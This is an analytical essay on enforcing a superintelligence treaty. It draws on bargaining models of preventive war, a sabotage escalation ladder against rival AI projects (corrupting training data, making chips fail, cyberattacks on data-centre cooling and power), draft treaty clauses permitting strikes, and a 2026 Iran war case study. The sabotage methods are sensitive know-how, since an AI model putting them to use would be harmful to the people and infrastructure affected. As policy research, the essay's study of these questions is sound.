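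Detection will become harder if algorithms keep improving. If they improve threefold a year, a result that takes a thousand H100s today would take 37 in three years and about a dozen in four, fewer than the 16 that the draft treaty would let anyone keep outside monitored facilities. The treaty's limits on research would then matter more, but inspectors would have to enforce them partly through interviews, and a few researchers are easier to hide than a data centre. If inspectors found such a project only weeks before it finished, no sanction in these examples would take effect in time, and some governments would consider an attack, which can destroy a data centre in a night.

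## When high stakes lead past sanctions to sabotage or force

A government that turns from sanctions to an attack on a rival's data centres risks a war that would leave both sides worse off than a deal, because fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. A state with an 80% chance of winning could take about 80% of a disputed territory by agreement, and both sides would avoid the losses of war. Political scientists have therefore asked why governments that reason well and know the facts ever fight. One answer is directly relevant to AI because it involves a state that grows much stronger in a short time.

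### A promise that a stronger state would not keep

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) traces some wars to hidden information. A government may conceal its strength or bluff about its resolve, and its rival then misjudges what it would accept. The paper also describes the commitment problem, which can lead to war even if both governments know everything. Suppose one state is about to become much stronger. It would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but both states know that nothing will hold it to its word, as the Political Violence at a Glance blog post *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon also doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power.

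Preventive force is an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, not to answer an imminent attack. A government that weighs every risk evenly could choose it, so it does not depend on the fear of loss that prospect theory describes.

In Fearon's model, two states divide a prize worth 1 in each period, and the winner of a war keeps all of it from then on. Let *p*₁ be the rising state's chance of winning now and *p*₂ its chance after its power has grown. Let *c* be the declining state's cost of fighting, and *δ*, between 0 and 1, the value it puts on the next period relative to this one. The most the rising state can offer today is the whole of today's prize. The declining state attacks anyway if

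*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

In words, the declining state attacks if its rival's odds are about to improve by enough to outweigh the cost of war, spread over the future. The formula applies as long as that cost is low enough for the declining state to keep threatening war later. If *δ* is 0.9, a jump in the rival's odds from 50% to 90% leads to war at any cost in that range, because the left side is 0.31 and the right side is at most 0.01. A rise from 50% to 55% never does, because the left side is slightly negative.

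An example with six periods shows how a more costly war changes the result. A state can claim half the prize now, but its share will fall to 0.1 after the first period. If it fights at once, it fixes its share at 0.5, less the cost of the war. If it waits, its rival can at most give it the whole prize in the first period and 0.1 in each of the other five.

| Choice | First period | Each later period | Total |
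|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Fight a war that costs 0.1 a period | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Fight a war that costs 0.35 a period | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.9 |

The state attacks if war lowers its payoff by less than 0.25 a period. It therefore attacks when the loss is 0.1 and waits when the loss is 0.35, as it might be against a nuclear-armed rival. Both choices would stay the same even if the rival left it nothing after the first period, because waiting would still give it 1.

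### Why speed matters

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds the same mechanism behind several kinds of war, each involving a large, rapid shift in power. If the declining state's share fell in even steps from 0.5 to 0.1 over the six periods, its rival could secure peace by giving it 0.8 of the prize in the first period, 0.64 in the second, and so on down to nothing in the sixth. These shares add up to 2.4, as much as the declining state would get from the less costly war, so a slightly larger total would make peace the better choice. The rival would also have reason to keep giving up these shares, because at every stage the declining state could still fight for as much as it was due to receive, a threat it would lose after a sudden fall in power.

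A government that expects AI progress to be gradual has much less reason to attack than one that expects AI to take over AI research and improve itself within months.

Powell also questions the common idea that states fight because they cannot divide the prize. Two equally strong states could toss a coin for AI supremacy instead of fighting, but the loser would have no reason to honour the result, so this too is a commitment problem. Disputes over things that make their owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, have the same structure. The same applies to chips, because a country that surrenders them has less to bargain with next time.

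### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to wreck it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. If a state builds superintelligence and controls it, its rivals are at its mercy, and if it loses control, they are still in danger. Rivals therefore have a reason to intervene whether they believe superintelligence will lead to dominance or catastrophe.

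In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures against a rival's AI project. A government begins by spying on the developer's staff, devices and buildings. It then moves to covert sabotage, such as corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, which helps hide the sabotage. Next come open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, followed by physical attacks, which the three think will probably be unnecessary. At the top are strikes on many data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

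This ladder does not include sanctions. Export controls belong to another part of the strategy, meant mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Hendrycks and colleagues consider treaties between great powers useless without the threat of force, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

Sabotage appeals to a declining state because the state loses much less than it would in a war. If sabotage reduces the state's payoff by 0.05 a period and works every time, the state in the six-period example gets 2.7, more than it would get from either war. The target's nuclear weapons protect it much less against sabotage than against invasion, unless sabotage is likely to start a war.

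The analogy between sabotage and nuclear deterrence is limited. A country can answer a nuclear attack after it has happened, using submarines that survived. Sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, so a rival that notices too late can no longer threaten to stop it. Covert sabotage can also delay a project without deterring anyone, because a developer who thinks that bad luck ruined a training run will start another. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but a government that reveals its methods helps its rival block them.

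Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel, is the best evidence so far on this kind of sabotage. It destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war, but Iran's nuclear programme kept growing afterwards. Such sabotage may be fairly safe, but a state may have to repeat it indefinitely against a target that is learning how to prevent it.

### Force as the last step of a treaty

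The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues puts economic measures before force. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. If the agreement's Executive Council finds a violation, Article XI lets it require closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Article XII allows a member to take Protective Actions against any state, member or not, on credible evidence that the state is building superintelligence or is about to. These actions include hacking the project, seizing its chips and destroying its hardware by military force.

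Members should first try trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". This exception may matter more than the rule. Even the well-prepared coalition in the earlier example needed 14 months to severely damage a violator, so any project within a year of success would be time-sensitive.

Article XII is also meant to keep an attack from growing into a larger war. The attacker must explain its purpose publicly, name its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not annex territory, overthrow a government or seize resources. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews the attack afterwards. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in 2026, presents the agreement as a way to avert military conflict by giving states workable alternatives. But the violator's promise to accept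 an air strike matters most, and a government that has just broken the treaty's central rule might not keep it.

The Council's initial members are the United States and China, and it decides by consensus, so either country could presumably block a finding against itself and prevent a formal call for sanctions. Each member could still impose its own sanctions or launch its own attack, since Article XII does not require the Council's prior approval. But sanctions severe enough to hurt either country would need many participants, while one strong country can carry out an air strike alone. The draft may therefore make force easier to organise than sanctions when the target is one of the two states most able to build superintelligence.

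The draft closes the loophole that North Korea used when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A member must give a year's notice before leaving, and must hand over or disable its large chip clusters during that year. A state that leaves and later works on superintelligence remains open to attack. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that permanently shut them down, or make chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. A violator would then lose its compute within minutes, without an embargo or bombing. Each government would have to trust the other never to use the switch to win an ordinary dispute.

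### Reassurance from the leader

The draft agreement threatens the violator, while Patell and Guest consider how a leading state could make an attack seem unnecessary. They propose that the United States show restraint by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. The obstacle is again the commitment problem. A promise that binds the country today may not bind it once it is overwhelmingly strong, and even if its present leaders are sincere, they may change their minds or lose office.

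Accepting losses can show that a government is serious about a threat, but Patell and Guest find that it does little to prove good intentions. An aggressive government gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack during its rise, so it would accept the same losses just as readily and break its word later. To reassure others, a signal has to make later aggression impossible or more damaging to the government that sends it.

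The United States could deposit valuable assets with a third party, which would keep them if Washington broke its promise. Chips suit this purpose because American companies could keep using them remotely while they sat in a country able to seize or destroy them. In the six-period example, the rising state has to leave its rival 0.28 in each later period, instead of 0.1, to make waiting as good as the cheaper war. Breaking that promise would gain it 0.18 in each of five periods, or 0.9 in all, so its deposit would have to be worth more than that. The rising state would not have to promise an equal share, but the deposit would be nearly a whole period's prize, and a state with superior weapons might take it back by force.

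Patell and Guest also suggest that Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, that developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, and that engineers might one day build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. They admit that no single measure would be enough and that the strongest ones are speculative.

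They are more hopeful because a real rival would not be certain of its fate. It might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. Suppose the declining state in the example will keep half the prize if the feared shift never comes. If war costs 0.1 and the leader concedes the whole first-period prize, the declining state attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than 55% likely. A government that was 80% sure of each of the three points would put the overall chance at 51% and would wait. If the leader conceded only half of the first-period prize, the threshold would fall to 30% and the same government would attack. Modest reassurance may be enough, provided that the leader also gives something up early.

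An American promise not to conquer anyone would not reassure a rival government that expects the United States to lose control of its AI and cause a catastrophe. To address that fear, the United States would have to stop or slow the project and let other states verify that it had done so.

### Finding the project, destroying it and surviving the response

All plans for sabotage or force assume that a government can tell when a rival is close to success. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. A government could therefore bomb an ordinary data centre or overlook the dangerous one. Both sides could also expect to win a war. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at fifty-fifty.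 Fearon recounts that Japan could not correct the Russians without giving away its plans.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying on most AI companies takes little more than an unknown flaw in their phones or messaging software. They add that the threat of sabotage gives governments leverage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site obeys the rules. Their argument is convincing about finding a large project but less so about judging its progress. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that shifts in power large enough to cause preventive war usually come from deliberate weapons programmes, which a rival can often deter if it can detect them. By their reasoning, the danger of preventive war is greatest when detection is poor.

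Better information can also make war more likely. Powell gives the example of Britain in 1939. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government grew more confident that no concession it could accept would satisfy him, and it chose to fight. Inspectors who confirmed that a rival was months from superintelligence would likewise remove the uncertainty that had been holding other governments back.

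An attacker also has to destroy enough of the programme. Scher and colleagues warn that small, scattered clusters would be much harder to police, and they propose banning research into training methods that use them. More efficient chips would make a data centre easier to hide, because it would draw less power. A government could also bury its machines. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They also think insiders and hackers could still get in. The delay and cost might discourage a company more than a government with a stake of 20% of GDP, or about $6 trillion for the United States.

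Even a successful strike may only delay a rival, since its researchers keep their knowledge and can store copies of the model elsewhere. If an attack in the six-period example postponed the shift by one period, the declining state would get 0.4 twice and 0.1 four times, for a total of 1.2. That is less than the 1.5 it could get at best by waiting. A state that expected no concessions would still attack, because waiting would then bring only 1.

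The third objection concerns escalation. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity. They also offer the reply that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Kennedy later put the chance of war at between one in three and even. But he had photographs of missiles to show the world, and he chose a naval blockade over the air strikes some of his advisers wanted.

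A declining state can accept a high risk of escalation if it could bear the resulting war, but a much lower one if it could not. In the example, sabotage that costs 0.05 a period is better than waiting unless it has more than a two in three chance of starting a war that costs 0.35. If the war would cost 1 a period, twice what the state has to defend, that limit drops to about one in five.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

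Experts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the extreme that considers it most likely, and a 2025 working paper for RAND, an American research organisation, by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, is closer to Hendrycks's view. It applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state builds it, mainly because of the commitment problem.

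The sceptics have some historical support. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme, and Kennedy's government sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its bomb the next month. China could not then have retaliated with nuclear weapons, whereas both leading AI powers now could. But American leaders expected China to become one more nuclear power, not to dominate all the others.

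The RAND view currently seems the better guide to whether the United States and China would bomb each other. Leaders would have to be fairly sure they faced a sudden and permanent loss of power to accept the risk, and few show that they expect one. The RAND view would be much less reliable if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself from week to week. Cyber sabotage seems more likely than bombing because it costs little, is easy to deny and has a precedent between hostile states. A smaller country without nuclear weapons is in far more danger of a strike than either superpower.

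### Would the threat of force strengthen sanctions?

The threat of force could strengthen sanctions by making defiance more dangerous. Take the earlier target, which has a stake of 20 and holds out against sanctions that cost it 6, and suppose that an attack would destroy its project and do further damage worth 10. Without sanctions, the target stops only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above about 67%. With sanctions, a chance of about 47% is enough, because the target has less to gain by continuing.

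The threat of force can also make other governments more willing to accept the economic losses that sanctions cause. Fear that Israel would bomb Iran was one reason European governments agreed in 2012 to stop buying Iranian oil. A country that depends on Chinese minerals might likewise accept an embargo it would otherwise refuse if it thought the alternative was an American strike on a Chinese data centre. The threat could equally deter it from joining if it saw sanctions as the first step towards a war.

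Over time, however, force may come to look cheaper than sanctions. Powell shows that a state may prefer fighting if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Similarly, if sanctions cost the sender 1% of GDP a year and an attack has an expected cost of 8%, the sender might prefer to attack once it thinks the target will hold out for more than eight years. If the target is only months from success, sanctions will not work in time and the sender may skip them. Sanctions are therefore most attractive relative to force when the wait is neither very short nor very long, or when the target is likely to give in soon.

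Sanctions also give the target warning and time to copy its models, scatter its chips and move work underground, which makes a later strike less effective. A state that expects to attack eventually therefore has reason to attack at once. A state that hopes for compliance has to convince the target that no attack will follow if it complies, and the fates of Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi give the target reason to doubt that.

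## The Iran war of 2026 as a test of costly enforcement

The United States has put Iran under nearly every form of pressure discussed so far, including sanctions, sabotage, air strikes, a war and a naval blockade, and Iran has still not surrendered its enriched uranium. The war is the best recent evidence of what a powerful state will give up to stop a dangerous programme, although the American and Israeli governments also had other aims.

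### From sabotage to blockade

Neither the Stuxnet worm nor Israel's assassinations of several leading nuclear scientists stopped Iran's nuclear programme. On 12 June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found Iran in breach of its inspection commitments for the first time since 2005. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, and Donald Trump declared the programme "obliterated".

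The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) lists the targets as Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defences, missile and drone launch sites, and airfields. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, at American bases and at the Gulf states that host them. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the Persian Gulf's only sea outlet, which had carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil.

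| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April | A two-week ceasefire begins |
| 13 April | After talks fail in Islamabad, the United States blockades Iran's ports |
| 21 April | The United States extends the ceasefire indefinitely |
| 17 June | Trump and Iran's president sign a memorandum to end the war, and the blockade ends the next day |
| 8 July | The ceasefire collapses |
| 14 July | The United States restores the blockade |
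| Early September | Both sides strike tankers in the war's biggest wave of attacks on shipping |

The two governments disagree about who broke the June memorandum. The ceasefire collapsed when Iran attacked merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz. But according to *Iran's Navy vows to keep Hormuz closed* (2026), from Press TV, which gives the Iranian state's version, Article 5 of the memorandum had made Iran responsible for reopening and managing the strait. In this account, Washington violated the deal by undermining Iran's control, resuming air strikes and restoring the blockade.

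In early December the standoff continued without full-scale fighting. A Revolutionary Guards navy official said Iran would soon carry out plans to counter the blockade, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Will Soon Carry Out Plans to Counter US Blockade* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Three oil tankers sink in Hormuz* reported the Guards' statement that one tanker had hit a mine on a route Iran considers unauthorised. On 6 December, Press TV's *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington’s biggest dilemma* (2026) reported renewed military threats from Trump and seven Iranian conditions for ending the war.

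### The missing uranium

The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of material like Iran's 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but inspectors have not been able to carry them out since the bombing of June 2025. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence how much of the uranium survived or where it is.

The agency also has not seen Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

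Iran told the agency that month that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran may well be hiding something, but its objection is also reasonable, because an honest list of surviving sites would give its enemies a list of targets. The United States has also offered up to $20 million for information about the programme, which does not reassure Iran.

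Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said in November that Iran would not remove "a single atom", according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Earlier that month, a foreign ministry spokesman had said that "surrender is not in our vocabulary", as quoted in Cregor's *Iran rules out removal of enriched uranium* (2026).

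Force therefore denied Iran much of its nuclear capability but did not make it comply on the uranium, and the outside world lost much of what it knew about the programme. Air strikes can wreck an enrichment plant, but they may miss 440 kilograms of uranium, which a few trucks can carry away. A government under attack could hide a finished AI model even more easily, because it would fit on a few storage drives. The government would also have strong reasons to expel the inspectors who had been counting its chips.

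### What Americans paid

The Pentagon's estimate of its own spending on the war nearly doubled in less than seven months. *Pentagon Estimate for Iran War Cost Rises to $29 Billion* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports a rise from $25 billion in late April to $29 billion in May. The estimate reached $37.5 billion in July, and *Iran war costs surpass $48B* (ABC News, 2026) put it at $48.3 billion by 13 November. This last figure covers operations and replacing equipment and munitions, but not damage to American bases. Sources quoted in *Hegseth says Iran war has cost $37.5 billion* (CBS News) thought the total could be far higher, partly because of that damage.

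Americans also paid more for fuel. Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost about $73 a barrel before the war. The price rose by about two thirds to its peak in late April (Cabral 2026, *Oil prices swing between war risk and diplomacy*) and was back below $72 on 1 July, two weeks after the memorandum. It passed $100 again in September (Somasekhar and Mukherjee 2026, *Brent settles at over $100 a barrel as Middle East conflict intensifies*) and closed at $116.72 on 23 October, the highest since April (Lucas 2026, *US War on Iran, Day 240*). By mid-November it had fallen 32% from its October peak, although diesel was still scarce.

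Researchers at Brown University's Costs of War project estimated in May that higher petrol and diesel prices had cost American consumers more than $40 billion, or over $300 per household. The total was more than the Pentagon said it had spent on the war by then.

| Cost to Americans | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending to 13 November, without damage to bases | $48.3 billion | 0.16% |
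| Dearer petrol and diesel, to May only | $40 billion | 0.13% |
| Second blockade to 13 November, probably part of the first row | $4 billion | 0.01% |

If the extra fuel bill had doubled by November, the first two costs would come to nearly $130 billion, or about 0.4% of GDP. That is close to what Europe chose to give up each year over Ukraine. The national loss is smaller, because the United States exports more oil and fuel than it imports, and its producers earned more when prices rose. But few drivers own enough oil shares to gain more from higher prices than they lose.

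The last row uses the blockade's cost of $32.5 million a day, which the acting Navy secretary confirmed to the Senate. At that rate, a year of the blockade would cost about $12 billion, or 0.04% of GDP. Most of the American losses therefore came from the fighting and from Iran's retaliation in the strait, just as most of Europe's losses in 2022 came from Russia's decision to cut off gas.

### Losses to countries outside the dispute

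By 19 November the world had lost 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas, according to International Energy Agency figures in Sputnik's *Global Market Lost 2.8Bln Barrels of Oil Due to Middle East Crisis* (2026). That much oil would have met world demand for nearly four weeks. The agency, which advises oil-importing countries, called the conflict the biggest threat to energy security in history, according to Euronews' *Iran conflict sparks historic energy security threat, IEA warns* (2026).

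Some of the heaviest losses fell on countries that had not started the war. The United Nations Development Programme estimated in March that the war could reduce Arab countries' output by $120 billion to $194 billion. An Iranian strike on Qatar's main gas complex disabled 17% of the country's capacity to produce liquefied gas, and repairs may take three to five years. The Philippines declared a state of emergency, and Pakistan, Bangladesh and Vietnam ran short of fuel.

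Few such countries blamed Iran and joined the coalition against it, apart from Gulf states that Iran had bombed. When Trump asked NATO and China in March to help reopen the strait, they declined. Iran gave others a reason to stay out by letting some Chinese, Indian, Russian and Pakistani ships through, and it charged some vessels up to $2 million for passage. A state that broke an AI agreement could use its minerals in the same way, selling them only to countries that did not impose sanctions.

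Iran's economy is only about one seventy-fifth the size of America's, yet one narrow waterway gave it this much leverage. China supplies a far wider range of goods, in far larger quantities. But the world economy absorbed the shock better than many had feared. In July the International Monetary Fund still expected it to grow by 3% in 2026, partly because demand created by the AI boom offset the loss of oil. Exporters also found ways to ship more as the year went on, and by mid-November Gulf exports had recovered to nearly three quarters of their prewar level, according to International Business Times' *Oil Prices Have Fallen 32% From October Peak* (2026).

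### Iran under blockade

Iran suffered much more than the United States. It lost its supreme leader, many commanders, and Ali Larijani, one of its most senior security officials. But the state survived. Mojtaba Khamenei, who had been wounded, succeeded his father as supreme leader, and Rezaei took over the security council in August.

Iran's economy was in trouble before the war. Inflation exceeded 40% in 2025 and the currency collapsed that December, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the "grand culmination" of American pressure. By September 2026 the second blockade had stopped new oil shipments from the Persian Gulf, and Iran was selling off the oil it had stored in tankers at sea.

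Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said in October that the blockade had halted $25 billion of crude exports. That looks high for three months, since Iran would have earned $14 billion in that time at its 2024 export rate of about 1.5 million barrels a day and a price of $100 a barrel. Even the lower estimate, a loss of $150 million a day, amounts to about 14% of Iran's GDP a year, assuming a GDP of $400 billion. Iran loses nearly five dollars for every dollar the US Navy spends on the blockade. Relative to GDP, the burden on Iran is about 350 times the burden on the United States.

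From 14 July to 6 December, lost exports at that rate would have cost Iran about 5% of a year's GDP, less whatever it earned from the stored oil. Iran had also suffered months of bombing. In the two-threshold model, a government that accepts such losses rather than comply must value its programme at more than 5. This holds only if compliance would have ended the losses, which Iran had strong reasons to doubt. The United States had abandoned the 2015 deal while Iran was keeping to it, and had attacked in February during negotiations. Iran's refusal may therefore show distrust as much as attachment to its uranium.

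Iran did bargain when it was offered something it could use. It signed the June memorandum after two months of the first blockade. In November, its terms for reopening the strait included sanctions relief, access to frozen funds, and an end to the blockade and to fighting across the region. It was willing to reopen the strait, which it can close again, but not to give up the uranium, which it could not quickly replace.

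Each side also seems to think that time favors it. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in November that the economic campaign was "so devastating" that major combat operations were unnecessary. Iranian state television points to high energy prices and the Republicans' election defeat as signs that Washington is running out of patience. At least one side is probably wrong, but as long as both believe time favors them, neither has much reason to concede first.

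### Did Washington know what it was choosing?

The American government prepared for the fighting by assembling its largest force in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq. There is much less sign that it was ready for months of disruption in the strait. On 9 March Trump called the war "very complete, pretty much" and said the strait had reopened, but six days later he was asking other countries to help open it.

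Trump's handling of oil sanctions also suggests that he misjudged how much the war would raise oil prices. In 2018 he softened his own sanctions on Iranian oil to keep the price below $100 a barrel. In March 2026, weeks after starting a war that pushed the price well above $100, he eased sanctions on Russian oil to limit the damage. A government that had knowingly accepted expensive oil might also have sought extra supplies, but it would more likely have arranged them before the first strike.

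The decision to restore the blockade in July is better evidence of tolerance for costly enforcement. By then officials had seen the price of oil rise by two thirds and fall back, and the midterm elections were less than four months away. They may again have expected quick results, and ignoring Iran's attacks on shipping would have damaged American credibility, but they could foresee the danger to fuel prices.

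They also kept looking for less costly ways to continue. According to Lucas, the administration was threatening in October to attack Iran again, but only after the elections. That month it also suspended its sanctions on Russian diesel. On 9 November, six days after the vote, Trump said the war was "effectively over" militarily, but the blockade continued. The United States thus seems to have incurred the large costs of the war without planning to, then deliberately accepted the smaller costs of continuing it.

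### What the voters thought it was worth

Polls showed that the American public opposed the war. In May Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat, told the defence secretary that the government was "forcing people to pay more at the pump" for the war. In November the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. ABC News reports that the war and its economic effects contributed to the defeat, though nobody can say how many seats the war decided.

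A loss of perhaps 0.4% of GDP contributed to the ruling party losing its majorities, which is a serious warning for any government planning costly enforcement. Sanctions that cost 2% of GDP would cause a loss more than four times as large, though subsidies like Europe's might hide part of it from voters.

Despite this result, Americans might still pay for something they thought vital. The government gave them several reasons for the war: preventing an Iranian bomb, bringing down the regime, responding to its massacre of protesters and taking control of Iran's oil and gas. The nuclear argument was hard to reconcile with Trump's claim in 2025 that he had obliterated the programme. In February he warned that Iran was developing missiles able to reach the United States, but American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need until 2035 to develop them. Voters who believed Trump's 2025 claim,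 or the intelligence agencies, had little reason to accept $300 in extra fuel costs.

In March 2022, most Americans polled supported a ban on Russian oil even if petrol became more expensive. Russia had just invaded a neighbour, whereas in 2026 the United States struck first. The 2022 respondents had also hardly begun to pay higher prices. These two explanations for the support are hard to separate, but both suggest that a government enforcing an AI agreement would need to persuade the public of the danger before prices rose. That would be harder if officials had recently said that the violator's programme was years behind or already destroyed.

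### How far the case resembles an AI violation

The Iran war is a poor test of enforcement in one important respect, because Iran could not be sure that stopping its nuclear programme would save its government. The attack began by killing the head of state, which made it hard to present as a limited penalty. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would bar members from overthrowing a government when they attack a forbidden AI project. A violator that trusted this rule would have less reason than Iran did to resist to the end, although the fate of Iran's leaders may make the rule harder to trust.

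The timing does not fit the usual account of preventive war either, because Iran was hardly a rising state in February 2026. It had lost its main nuclear plants, its currency had collapsed and protests had shaken the government. Israel and the United States may have feared what Iran could do with the missing uranium. They may also have seen a chance to defeat a weakened enemy, in which case the losses they accepted are weaker evidence of how much they valued stopping a bomb. The two countries' stakes also differed. Israel is within range of Iranian missiles, and its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had lobbied Trump for the attack.

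Above all, Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the United States and Israel could bomb it repeatedly and expect to survive the response. Neither could do the same to China, nor could China do so to the United States. Blockading a nuclear power might be less dangerous than bombing it, but would still require stopping or disabling ships bound for its ports, as American forces have done to ships bound for Iran.

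Smaller countries with large data centres are more exposed to attack. In October Iran threatened to retaliate against data centres and AI facilities in the Gulf, along with oil sites and undersea cables. These facilities were therefore potential targets in a war over uranium, before there was any international agreement on AI to break.
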